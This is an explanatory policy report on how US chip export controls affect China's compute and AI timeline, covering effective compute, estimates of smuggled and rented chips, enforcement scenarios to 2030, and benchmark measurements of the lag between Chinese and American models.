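# How chip export controls shift a rival's AI timeline when algorithmic progress drives catch-up

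## What chip controls are meant to delay

The United States restricts sales to China of advanced AI chips, which train and run large AI models, and of the machines that make those chips. Washington tightened these export controls in 2022. In Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen*, Chris Miller, who wrote *Chip War*, says "the real cause" was the National Security Council's conclusion that advanced chips would drive progress in AI. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) describes the aim as slowing Chinese AI and giving the United States longer to advance its own.

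It is hard to say how long chip controls delay a rival, because chips are only one ingredient of an AI model, and a follower might use better algorithms to do what the leader did with more chips. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) lists data, algorithms and computing power as the technical inputs, which skilled people combine. Anyone who obtains an algorithm can copy it without depriving its first owner of it. Chips are physical goods, and a handful of firms dominate key steps in making them, so a government can keep them from a buyer. The controls therefore restrict the input that is easiest to withhold and leave a rival free to improve the others.

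The "leader" here is the country or developer with the most capable models, which together make up the frontier, and the "follower" is the one behind. The United States is currently the leader and China is the follower.

### Compute and effective compute

*Compute* is the computing power that developers use to train AI models, run them and experiment with them. They measure it in arithmetic operations or, more loosely, in chips. *Algorithmic progress* is any improvement in methods or data that lets a model reach the same capability with less training compute. The research group Epoch AI prefers the name "software progress", since better training data may account for most of the gain. *Effective compute* combines the two:

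effective compute = training compute × efficiency of the algorithms

Suppose the leader trains a model on 100,000 chips, and the follower has 10,000 chips of the same kind for the same number of weeks. Then someone finds a method that needs a tenth of the operations.

| | Chips | Efficiency | Effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader, old method | 100,000 | 1 | 100,000 |
| Follower, old method | 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 |
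| Follower, new method | 10,000 | 10 | 100,000 |
| Leader, new method | 100,000 | 10 | 1,000,000 |

A follower with a tenth of the leader's chips and algorithms ten times as efficient matches the leader's effective compute only while the leader keeps using the old algorithms. Once both use the new ones, the gap is tenfold again. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) therefore judges an efficiency gain by whether it helps the side with fewer chips more than the side with many, because only such a gain narrows the gap.

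The follower still gains the ability to build what the leader could build earlier. How long it waits depends on how fast efficiency improves, which most estimates put at several-fold a year, with very wide error. The formula is also a simplification, because some improvements save a larger factor of compute in larger training runs. Epoch AI gives the transformer, the design behind today's language models, as an example. A method that cuts the compute the leader needs by a factor of ten might cut it by only five for a follower with smaller runs.

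### Three uses of the same chips

The example included only the chips in one large training run. Developers also need chips to test new methods, check that they still work at larger scale, and serve users (inference). Experiments account for most of AI companies' compute spending, according to Epoch AI.

A shortage of chips for training limits the model that the follower can build now. A shortage for experiments limits how quickly the follower finds better methods, so it can hold back models that are still years away. A shortage for serving limits how many people and firms can use an existing model.

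*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) presents an economic model in which a leader and a follower divide their compute among serving customers, research on stronger models and safety research. A follower short of chips can protect its largest training run by serving fewer users or running fewer experiments. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) makes the same point by comparing China to a manufacturer with few production lines, which can still turn out one flagship product but makes fewer units, pays more for each and has less room to try new designs. Even with roughly a tenth of American compute, China could concentrate enough chips on a few priority projects to train competitive models. One strong Chinese model is therefore weak evidence that the controls have failed, since they may have reduced experiments or service to users instead.

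Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the American advantage lies more in its stock of chips, about nine times China's, than in its research lead of a few months. Suppose China has one unit of compute and the United States has nine. If each spends half a unit on research, the United States has 8.5 units left for running AI systems and China has 0.5, a ratio of 17 to 1. The United States could then deploy far more AI labour than China even if their models were equally good.

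The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) gives a reason to expect less from limits on deployment. Open models, which anyone can download and run, reduce the compute a factory needs to use AI well. Chinese manufacturers can therefore collect valuable industrial data without the newest hardware, even if the controls limit frontier training. This fits RAND's argument if the factory tasks are light enough for small models, but fits it poorly if the valuable work needs large numbers of frontier-level AI agents.

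### Which date moves

"Delaying AI" can mean delaying any of three dates for a given system. The frontier date is when anyone first builds it, the follower date is when the follower builds it, and the wide-access date is when it becomes cheap enough for many groups to build.

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why these dates come in that order. Better hardware and better algorithms both lower the cost of training a model to a given level of performance. Training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. As the cost falls, actors with smaller budgets can reach the same level, which Pilz and colleagues call an access effect, and an actor with a fixed budget can train a better model, which they call a performance effect.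 The largest investor reaches a new capability first, a smaller one follows, and many more come later. By then the largest investor usually has a better model, unless performance in that field has a ceiling.

Chip controls mainly delay the follower date. They take no chips from the leader, so they barely change the frontier date. They might delay it slightly, because American companies also learn from published Chinese research, and fewer Chinese experiments would give them less to learn from. The wide-access date depends on hardware prices and algorithms worldwide, and on whether any developer releases an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Many of the developers that release such models are Chinese, so controls that slow them might also delay the wide-access date, unless someone else releases an equivalent model.

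How long controls delay the follower is different from how far the follower trails the leader. Suppose the leader builds a system in January and the follower builds it in July, six months later. If the follower would have built it in May with free access to chips, the controls delayed it by two months. If the follower would have built it the previous November, they delayed it by eight. Nobody can observe the date without controls, so every estimate of the delay depends on a model of what the follower would have done.

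Which delay matters depends on the purpose of the controls. In *Can China Build Advanced AI Without Advanced Chips?*, Hampton (2025) asks whether relative or absolute capability matters. The time between the frontier date and the follower date matters to a government that wants to stay ahead, while the follower date itself matters to one that wants to keep a particular capability from a rival, such as a tool for finding software vulnerabilities. Hampton warns that algorithmic progress could undermine a chip ban meant for this second purpose, since the follower may eventually need only the chips it already has.

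### Lag and catch-up time

The *lag* is how long ago the leader reached the follower's current capability. A commenter on *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform* (Abu Baker, 2026) calculated a lag of six months using Epoch AI's index of benchmark results. The Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro, released on 23 October 2026, scores 162 on the index, a score that the American model GPT-5.5 Pro had passed on 23 April. Jake Sullivan, a former US national security adviser, also put the American lead at about six months, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026).

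*Catch-up time* is how long the follower would need to reach the leader's present level if the leader stopped. The lag is how long ago the leader was at the follower's present level. Gan shows that the two differ whenever the follower learns from the leader.

Gan's model divides the follower's progress into two parts. *Own research* comes from the follower's own compute and researchers. *Diffusion* comes from knowledge that the leader developed, whether it travels through publications, through people who change jobs or through the outputs of the leader's models. In the simplest version own research adds a fixed amount of capability, a, each month. Diffusion closes a fixed share, δ, of the remaining gap G. After the leader stops, the gap shrinks at the rate

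a + δG

and reaches zero after

catch-up time = (1/δ) × ln(1 + δG/a)

In a simple example, the leader gains 10 capability points a month and is 60 points ahead. The follower also gains 10 points a month, 2 from its own research and 8 from diffusion, so its lag is 60 ÷ 10, or six months. If the leader halts, the follower still gains 10 points a month at first, but its gains from diffusion shrink as the gap closes because there is less left to learn. After six months it has covered about 41 of the 60 points and is gaining about 4.5 points a month. It catches up after twelve months, twice the original lag. A follower that made all 10 points a month through its own research would catch up in six.

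Chip controls can lengthen a follower's catch-up time much more than its lag. Suppose that controls halve the follower's own research, from 2 points a month to 1, and leave the rate of diffusion alone. While the leader keeps moving, the gap widens until diffusion makes up the loss, and it settles at 67.5 points. The lag rises only from six months to 6.75, but catch-up time rises from twelve months to about seventeen. An observer who tracked only the lag would see little effect, even though the policy had made the follower much more dependent on the leader. This result assumes that diffusion needs no chips. If the follower must run many experiments to copy a method, controls slow diffusion as well.

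Gan's own calibration also uses a six-month lag and a twelve-month catch-up time, both judgments taken from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The model reproduces those times only if diffusion supplies 81 per cent of the follower's initial progress, a share that nobody has measured directly.

tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, argue on similar grounds that policymakers should ask what the gap would look like if American companies slowed down. They separate "homegrown" from "US-derived" capabilities and count smuggled chips as US-derived. In the terms used here, smuggled chips add to the follower's compute and so to its own research, because a chip does the same work however it arrived. scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, likewise separates a forward-looking gap from a backward-looking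 one. A single number hides a further difference, since a model can match another at coding and still trail it elsewhere.

### Two opposing intuitions

One view of chip controls is that compute decides who leads. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that better algorithms multiply the value of compute but do not replace it, and that finding them takes compute. Anthropic reasons that a company with more chips can run more experiments and discover more improvements, and that its advantage compounds as AI models take over more of the research. It thinks that tighter controls, together with action against Chinese companies that train on American models' outputs, could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. Anthropic competes with those companies, so it has a commercial interest in the policy. Epoch AI takes a similar view more cautiously, concluding that efficiency gains probably cannot make up for a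 tenfold shortage of compute.

On the other view, chip limits can only delay a rival, because if the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling, a fixed stock of chips will eventually be enough. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, came close to OpenAI's o1 on some benchmarks within months. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, against a speculative 4 × 10²⁵ for o1, the same tenfold gap as in the example above. *Faced with less compute and fewer tokens, Chinese AI labs are tightening* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that Chinese companies have continued to narrow the gap through efficiency. US federal agencies attribute this to training on American models, but analysts say that is not the only explanation. Chatham House expects export controls to largely fail in their aim if used alone, and not just because of smuggling.

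Both sides can accept the arithmetic of effective compute but disagree about where better algorithms come from and how evenly they spread. If companies with more chips find most of the improvements and adopt everyone else's as quickly as their own, a tenfold shortage of chips remains at least a tenfold shortage of effective compute. If the follower learns more from the leader than the leader learns from it, the shortage of effective compute shrinks even if the follower gets no more chips.

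## How chip controls change a rival's computing power

Chip controls can delay a rival only by reducing the compute it can use. Chinese AI developers get compute by importing chips legally, buying Chinese-made chips, obtaining restricted chips diverted to China, and renting chips in data centres abroad. American rules restricted direct sales of advanced chips in 2022 but did not cover most foreign rentals until November 2026.

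### The rules since 2022

In October 2022, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security restricted chip sales to China based on arithmetic speed and network bandwidth, the rate at which a chip exchanges data with other chips. Nvidia, the leading American designer of AI chips, then made the A800 and H800 for China, which matched its A100 and H100 in arithmetic speed but had slower networking. Chinese customers bought about 240,000 of these chips before the bureau restricted them in October 2023, according to *How Much Compute Does China Have?* by ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology.

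Nvidia designed the H20 to comply with the 2023 rules, which set much stricter limits on arithmetic. The chip had about 15 per cent of the arithmetic power of the H200, a leading chip of the time, but very fast memory. Training depends heavily on arithmetic, while serving users depends more on memory speed. According to ChinaTalk, the H20 is arguably better at serving users than the H100, even though the H100 is far faster at arithmetic. The 2023 rules therefore probably limited Chinese training more than AI services.

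The bureau expanded the controls again in December 2024, as ICLE's *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors* notes, and began requiring licences for the H20 in April 2025. Washington lifted that restriction in July, but China then restricted H20 imports, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026).

Much the same happened with the H200. In December 2025 the Trump administration opened sales of the chip to China. According to The Cipher Brief, the policy allows conditional exports to approved customers and gives the US government a share of the revenue. Tom's Hardware then reported that H200s were stuck at the Chinese border. In August 2026 the market research firm TrendForce still considered shipments highly uncertain (*China's Aggressive Push for High-End AI Chip Autonomy*, 2026). American permission to sell a chip adds to Chinese compute only if Beijing also lets the chip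 in.

Until November 2026, Chinese companies could legally rent chips abroad that they were not allowed to buy. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November, restricts such rentals. Exporters now need a licence if they know that advanced AI chips will go to a data centre that provides a "significant" volume of compute to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The requirement also applies when a data centre takes on such customers after its chips arrive. Data centres that already served them have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence. The bureau will judge applications case by case, and it exempts the recommendation systems that online shops and social networks use.

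*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), from the law firm Morrison Foerster, puts the threshold for "significant" at 12 million units of total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. *Silent Saboteurs* (2025), from Rhodium Group, a research firm that studies China, equates 790 million units with roughly 50,000 H100s, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. If each chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, 760 H100s would need about five months to perform the 4 × 10²⁴ operations that Epoch AI estimates for training DeepSeek-R1. The rule therefore leaves room for small projects, but not for a training run at today's frontier.

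The same rule requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk of diversion. American-owned buyers are exempt if the exporter reports the sale. The rule also leaves Chinese chip designers with fewer ways to get advanced chips from foreign foundries, the factories that make chips to other companies' designs. It repeals the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing plan from January 2025 that the government never enforced. These changes are in force, but the bureau is taking comments until 19 January 2027 and could revise them.

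On 23 November the bureau filed another rule, adding the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed and six related firms to the Entity List. Suppliers need a licence to sell controlled American goods to listed companies, and the bureau will normally refuse one for these seven. *Recursive Self-Denial* (Rhodium Group, December 2026) cites reports that the Commerce Department had stalled the listing for months, until a scandal broke over Megaspeed's ties to Nvidia. The rule cites a risk of diversion but does not find that any took place, as Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out. Singapore and the United States are still investigating, according to *Megaspeed on US blacklist* (Liang, 2026).

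The bureau had to name each of the seven firms because a rule that would extend such restrictions to the affiliates of certain listed companies is suspended until 10 January 2027 (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates*, 2026).

### Where Chinese companies get their compute

ChinaTalk estimated how much compute Chinese companies could use in spring 2026 by adding up the compute from all their sources. It measured chips in H100-equivalents, dividing each chip's peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic by that of an H100.

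| Source | H100-equivalents | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Diverted chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Compute rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

Legal imports are the easiest to count because the sellers are public companies that report their sales. Nearly half of the legally imported compute comes from H20s. Chinese customers bought about 1.5 million of them, or 224,000 H100-equivalents, though this measure understates their value for serving users. The count excludes H200s, and any estimate for all of 2026 depends heavily on how many of them China has allowed in.

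Huawei's Ascend 910B and 910C chips account for about 700,000 of the 904,000 H100-equivalents, and Alibaba, Baidu, Cambricon and several smaller Chinese firms supply the rest. These figures are based on the makers' specifications, and ChinaTalk is unsure that the chips perform as well in practice. TrendForce expected Chinese chips to take nearly 90 per cent of the country's high-end market in 2026. That share would be weak evidence that China has enough chips, because domestic suppliers can dominate a market that few foreign chips enter.

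Diversion is harder to measure. Epoch AI estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents had reached China illegally by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It combined two methods. The first started with indictments and press investigations, which allege that nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents were diverted or went missing, and adjusted for false allegations and undetected cases. This gave a central estimate of 530,000. The second estimated sales on China's grey market from the number of sellers and the volume each handles, and gave a central estimate of 700,000.

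Much of the uncertainty comes from not knowing what share of diversion investigators and journalists detect. Epoch AI puts that share anywhere between 10 and 80 per cent. Epoch's total is higher than ChinaTalk's partly because Epoch assumes that more of the chips diverted in 2025 were Nvidia's newer Blackwell models. One of these, the B200, has about 2.5 times the computing power of an H100.

The number of diverted chips can be uncertain even in a well-documented case. Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, according to press reports that Epoch AI cites, but Nvidia found the equivalent of about 86,000 at the company's sites. Epoch AI's model includes the possibility that none of the missing 50,000 reached China.

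More recent evidence suggests a larger flow. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), writing for the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, estimate in *No Red Flags* that the restricted Nvidia chips that have ended up in China draw more than 1.5 gigawatts of power. If an H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of servers and cooling, that is enough for over a million H100s.

Nanos and colleagues draw their public evidence from trade statistics. China reports server imports from Taiwan worth 75 times what Taiwan reports exporting to China. Part of the gap arises because China records where goods were made, while Taiwan records where it ships them. But servers that reach China through Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, which is consistent with AI servers and far too high for ordinary ones. Nanos and colleagues find at least $11 billion of this trade in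 2026. The customs category also includes ordinary servers, so the figure is good evidence that diversion is large but a poor measure of its size.

Rented compute is the largest and least certain item in ChinaTalk's count. Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes deals that were legal before the November rule. In one, Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s, or about 37,500 H100-equivalents, roughly fifty times the new threshold. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, calculates that renting even a modest share of American cloud compute could raise China's total compute by more than 60 per cent. ChinaTalk's central figures imply a similar increase, 56 per cent, from rentals worldwide.

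Delays in sending data between China and foreign data centres probably don't rule out large training runs on rented chips, although ChinaTalk thinks they probably do. The chips in a training run need fast links to one another, but the engineers who supervise it can be far away. The Carnegie Endowment reports that Alibaba and ByteDance have used data centres in South-East Asia to train their latest language models. Chinese restrictions on sending user data abroad may be a bigger obstacle, as one reader of ChinaTalk commented.

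The November rule threatens most of this rented compute. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that, in response, Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four South-East Asian countries, some data-centre operators with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their chips, and banks have paused related loans. They add that Chinese companies can still legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. The bureau could also approve many of the licences that foreign data centres now need, so the rule's effect on Chinese compute will depend on how many it approves.

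A companion article in ChinaTalk also arrived at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, by estimating how much compute China needs to train and serve its models. This agreement is weaker support than it seems, because the article put those needs at only about 558,000 H100-equivalents and reached 2.8 million by assuming that China uses 20 per cent of its total capacity at any time. Assuming 40 per cent instead would give 1.4 million.

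### What the estimates of the compute gap count

Estimates of the American advantage range from about three to one to about fourteen to one, largely because they compare different things. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives the lowest estimate. It projected that the United States would have 14.3 million AI accelerators at the end of 2025 and China 4.6 million. It counted chips regardless of speed and left out diverted chips and foreign cloud computing.

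Counting chips overstates China's computing power, as CSIS acknowledges. An H20 counts as one accelerator, though it has only 15 per cent of an H100's arithmetic power. At ChinaTalk's conversion rates, the 4.6 million Chinese accelerators amount to roughly 1.6 to 2.1 million H100-equivalents. Some of the inputs also look high, such as CSIS's figure of 790,000 A800s and H800s, which is more than three times ChinaTalk's.

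Adjusting for speed gives a much wider gap. King puts American cloud companies' holdings at about 16 million of the world's 20 million H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk's count implies about 1.8 million inside China, so the ratio is about nine to one, the same as Parrack's. But if Chinese companies rent another million from American clouds, China can use 2.8 million and the American clouds have 15 million left for everyone else. Counting chips by user instead of by owner therefore lowers the ratio to a little over five to one.

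National totals are also a poor guide to how many chips a country can put into one project. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, has about 7 per cent of the capacity of the largest American site. Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit* cites an estimate that OpenAI has about as much compute as the whole Chinese AI industry.

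CSIS, like RAND, expects China to concentrate its chips. It thought China could already assemble 100,000 chips for one cluster and might later manage 300,000 to 500,000. By 2030, however, a single frontier model might need millions of chips, so a mix of diverted, downgraded and domestic ones would no longer be enough. The Horinger estimate suggests that Chinese companies have not yet concentrated as much compute in one place as American companies have. They might instead spread a training run across several sites, which CSIS says they reportedly do already.

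### How enforcement could change the gap by 2030

Rhodium Group projects the compute gap under two American policies, measuring it as the compute installed in the United States divided by all the compute available to Chinese firms, wherever the chips are. Under "robust enforcement", Washington restricts remote access, acts against smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences. Under a "transactional" policy, Washington lets Chinese companies rent compute through the large American cloud providers. Rhodium projects each policy both with and without a successful expansion of Chinese chip production.

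| American policy | Gap in 2027 | Gap in 2030, weak Chinese production | Gap in 2030, strong Chinese production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust enforcement | 12x | 17x | 5x |
| Transactional | 7x (peak) | 5x | 3x |

Rhodium's enforcement scenario puts the 2027 gap at 12x, compared with 6x without robust enforcement. If American compute is the same in both cases, doubling the gap means Chinese firms lose half the compute they would otherwise have. A loss of that size is conceivable on ChinaTalk's figures, because rented and diverted compute together make up 52 per cent of its total. But enforcement cannot recover chips that are already in China. To halve Chinese compute by 2027, Washington would have to end most rentals and stop most new diversion within about a year. The 12x figure is therefore best read as the result of near-complete success. Rhodium thinks a muddled course between the two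 policies is most likely, partly because the administration fears Chinese retaliation.

The gap under the transactional policy also peaks slightly above 6x, probably because this policy still closes some sources of computing power. Rhodium Group thinks any coherent policy requires action against smuggling and unregulated rentals. Under the transactional policy, Washington would close those routes and offer supervised access instead.

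By 2030, domestic chip production greatly affects how much compute Chinese firms have under either American policy. With US compute set at 100 units in every case, Chinese firms have about 6 units under robust enforcement if domestic production disappoints and 20 if it succeeds. Under the more permissive transactional policy, they have 20 units if production disappoints and 33 if it succeeds. Successful production therefore adds 13 or 14 units, as does the switch from robust enforcement to the transactional policy.

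Rhodium Group calls domestic production the dominant variable late in the enforcement scenario. Enforcement has by then closed most other sources, so almost all the compute China adds after 2027 has to come from its own factories. Because growth compounds, the gap between American and Chinese compute widens from 12x to 17x in three years if American compute grows about 12 per cent a year faster, and narrows to 5x if Chinese compute grows about 34 per cent a year faster. Neither difference would change the 2027 figure much, since new chip factories take years to build and equip.

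The table shows a 5x gap under both robust enforcement and the transactional policy. Under the transactional policy, China would rent much of its compute from American companies, and Washington could cut off that access. Washington would not have that option under robust enforcement, because China would have reached the gap with chips of its own. The ratio may also count some rented chips twice, as part of the American stock and as compute available to China.

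### Limits on Chinese chip production

The strong outcome depends mainly on Huawei and on SMIC, China's leading foundry. SemiAnalysis conservatively estimated that SMIC could process 45,000 wafers a month for advanced chips at the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. A wafer is a silicon disc that a factory cuts into many dies, the bare processors inside finished chips. Even the millions of dies in SemiAnalysis's baseline forecast for Huawei's Ascend chips would need at most 20,000 wafers a month.

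Wafer supply is therefore unlikely to be the tightest limit on Huawei's chip production. AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory to supply data fast enough that they don't sit idle. A shortage of this memory probably limits how many dies Huawei can turn into working chips. Chinese memory production should grow substantially in 2027 and 2028, which would ease the shortage.

Chip quality is another constraint. The most advanced factories print circuits with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. CSIS explains that SMIC uses older machines and has to build up each fine pattern in several exposures. Hudson Institute estimates that Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best, and that the gap could reach seventeen-fold by 2027. It says Huawei's recent Ascend 950PR still lags Nvidia's H100, which dates from 2022. Huawei must therefore make several chips to match one new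 Nvidia chip, and the number will rise if Nvidia keeps improving faster.

These limits make Rhodium's strong outcome look hard to reach. If American compute doubled every year, Chinese compute would have to grow about 2.7-fold a year to narrow the gap from 12x to 5x. SMIC's projected wafer capacity grows by only a third a year, so the rest would have to come from better chips, fewer defects, more memory and a larger share of wafers for AI. A Chinese EUV machine would help improve chips and reduce defects. CSIS reported that Huawei was testing a prototype and hoped for volume production by 2027, but going from a working prototype to a productive factory can take years.

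American controls on chipmaking tools directly affect this part of the forecast, while limits on rentals and chip sales have most of their effect sooner. Rhodium pairs each American policy with both weak and strong Chinese production. If tighter controls push China to build faster, as Nvidia's Jensen Huang argues, robust enforcement would make the 5x outcome more likely and the 17x outcome less likely.

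## How far Chinese models trail American ones

Chinese companies have far less compute than American ones, yet most measurements since 2025 put their best models only four to eight months behind. The size of the gap depends heavily on the test. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, trailed by about six weeks on one index and about five months on another.

### Converting scores into months

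To find when the leader passed the follower's present level, an evaluator must first score all the models on a common scale. A plain average of test results makes a poor scale, because developers report results on different tests and some tests are much harder than others. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, therefore borrows a method from exam marking called item response theory. It treats models as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions, and assumes that

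probability of solving a task = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

where θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty. A model whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds half the time. CAISI chooses the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results together, so a model does not lose ground for having taken harder tests.

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index (ECI) works in a similar way but, as scaling01 explains, also estimates how sharply each benchmark separates models of similar ability. The scale has no natural unit. For comparison, GPT-4 scored about 126, and GPT-5, released 29 months later, scored 150.

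In the scores Epoch AI published in May 2026, the Chinese model Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, received 151.6. The first American model to score higher was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which was released on 18 November 2025 and received 153.5. Kimi K2.6 was therefore five months behind at launch. The lag grows by a day every day until a better Chinese model appears, so by late May it was six months. Epoch AI reports a longer lag than estimates for a single model because it averages the lag over every day in a period, while those estimates usually measure it at launch.

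These scores are uncertain (Kimi K2.6's plausible range is 148 to 159), so an evaluator also needs a rule for when one model has matched another. Epoch AI recalculates the index many times on random samples of the test results, and counts a model as having caught up if it scores higher than the other model at least 5 per cent of the time. By this rule, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months between January and May 2026. If the rule instead required the open model to have the higher central score, the lag would be six months.

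Scores also change when new test results come in. In its data to December 2025, Epoch AI treated models within one point of each other as equal. DeepSeek V3.2 scored 144.6 in that data, about two points below OpenAI's o3. By May 2026 Epoch AI had revised both scores, and the difference was under a point. The revised scores also put DeepSeek V3.2 within a point of Grok 4, an American model from July 2025. The revision alone could shorten the Chinese lag on 1 December 2025 from seven and a half months to about four.

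Another method is to fit a trend line through each country's best models and measure the gap between the lines in months. scaling01 prefers this because it smooths out the timing of individual releases, though it is slow to show a real change of pace. On the ECI, comparing Kimi K3 with the nearest American models gives a lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months, while the trend lines give 6.1 months.

### Measurements since 2023

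The longest series comes from Epoch AI, which found that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025. The lag peaked at 14 months in May 2024, just before a Chinese model first surpassed GPT-4, and was four months at its shortest.

Epoch AI's comparison of open and closed models is a reasonable guide to how far Chinese models trailed American ones in early 2026, because nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight and the strongest open-weight models at the time were Chinese. The match is slightly inexact, since some open-weight models are American or French.

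The security company Recorded Future (2025) also estimated the gap, using public Elo ratings. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reported another estimate, from Mozilla.

| Date | Comparison | Lag in months | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 to December 2025 | Chinese and American models, ECI | 7 on average (4 to 14) | Epoch AI |
| May 2025 | Chinese and American models, public Elo ratings | 3 to 6 | Recorded Future |
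| January to May 2026 | Open-weight and closed models, ECI | 4, or 6 with the stricter rule | Epoch AI |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI's tests | 8 | CAISI |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3, Artificial Analysis Index | 1.2 to 1.6 | scaling01 |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3, ECI | 4.4 to 5.3 | scaling01 |
| By September 2026 | Chinese open-weight models, Mozilla report | 4 | Tom's Hardware |
| October 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, ECI | 6 | Commenter on Abu Baker's post |

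A steady trend is hard to find in these figures. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, from the Washington think tank Special Competitive Studies Project, measures the gap in ECI points instead of months. It puts the gap at roughly 26 points in September 2023, only 3 in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and about 9 by November 2025. A later comparison scores Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 163 and Kimi K3 at 158. A single release can move the gap by several points, so whether China appears to be catching up or falling behind depends heavily on the start and end dates chosen.

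### Why the measurements disagree

The choice of tests can affect the estimated gap more than the method of converting scores into months. DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old, while CAISI's tests put it level with GPT-5, which was about eight months old. CAISI checked that it was running the model properly by reproducing DeepSeek's result on one science test, so the disagreement probably comes from the choice of tests.

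On three mathematics contests, DeepSeek V4 solved 96 or 97 per cent of the problems and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 96 to 100 per cent. Both models scored too close to the maximum for these contests to measure the gap between them. On a set of difficult hacking challenges, DeepSeek V4 scored 32 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 71. On PortBench, an unpublished CAISI test of translating software into other programming languages, they scored 44 and 78.

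Developers can tune their models for public benchmarks much more easily than for private ones they have never seen. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly for this reason, so its estimates of the lag may be too short.

CAISI's overall scores imply that GPT-5.5 had more than twelve times DeepSeek V4's odds of solving a given task. If DeepSeek V4 solved a task half the time, GPT-5.5 would solve it about 93 per cent of the time. The gap is this large partly because CAISI gave five fields equal weight, including hacking and abstract reasoning, where DeepSeek V4 was furthest behind. CAISI is also part of the Commerce Department, which runs the export controls. But it chose its tests before seeing the results, which makes its estimate more credible than one based on tests a developer chose to publish.

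The two estimates for Kimi K3 differ for a similar reason. The Artificial Analysis Index gives 58 per cent of its weight to short coding problems and to agentic tasks, in which a model carries out a series of actions. scaling01 considers it a good measure of everyday usefulness but a poor one of general ability. In scaling01's trend lines, Chinese models overtake American ones on that index in late 2027 but never do on the ECI. Kimi K3 looked much weaker on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, where it scored below the seven-month-old GPT-5.2 Pro.

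User-preference leaderboards show the smallest gaps. Arena users vote for whichever of two answers they prefer, without knowing which models wrote them. Stanford's 2026 AI Index calls the gap between the two countries nearly closed on such a leaderboard. In July, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 ranked above Claude Opus 4.8, which had been Anthropic's flagship until June. Many everyday requests are easy enough for both models to answer well, so votes often depend on style. Arena is therefore a poor guide to which country could first automate AI research, though it is a good guide to which products people might choose.

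Percentage gaps are also easy to misread. The Chinese financial site 金融界, in *彭博：DeepSeek新模型发力，中美顶尖AI跑分差距缩至3%* (2026), relayed a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the best Chinese model was only 3 per cent behind, down from about 9 per cent in May. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) called this the smallest gap on record. The figure compares DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's score of 81.1 on the benchmark LiveBench with 83.4 for the best Anthropic model. Converting it into a time lag would require knowing when an American model first scored 81.1. DeepSeek's model ranked sixth in the world, so several others had already scored higher.

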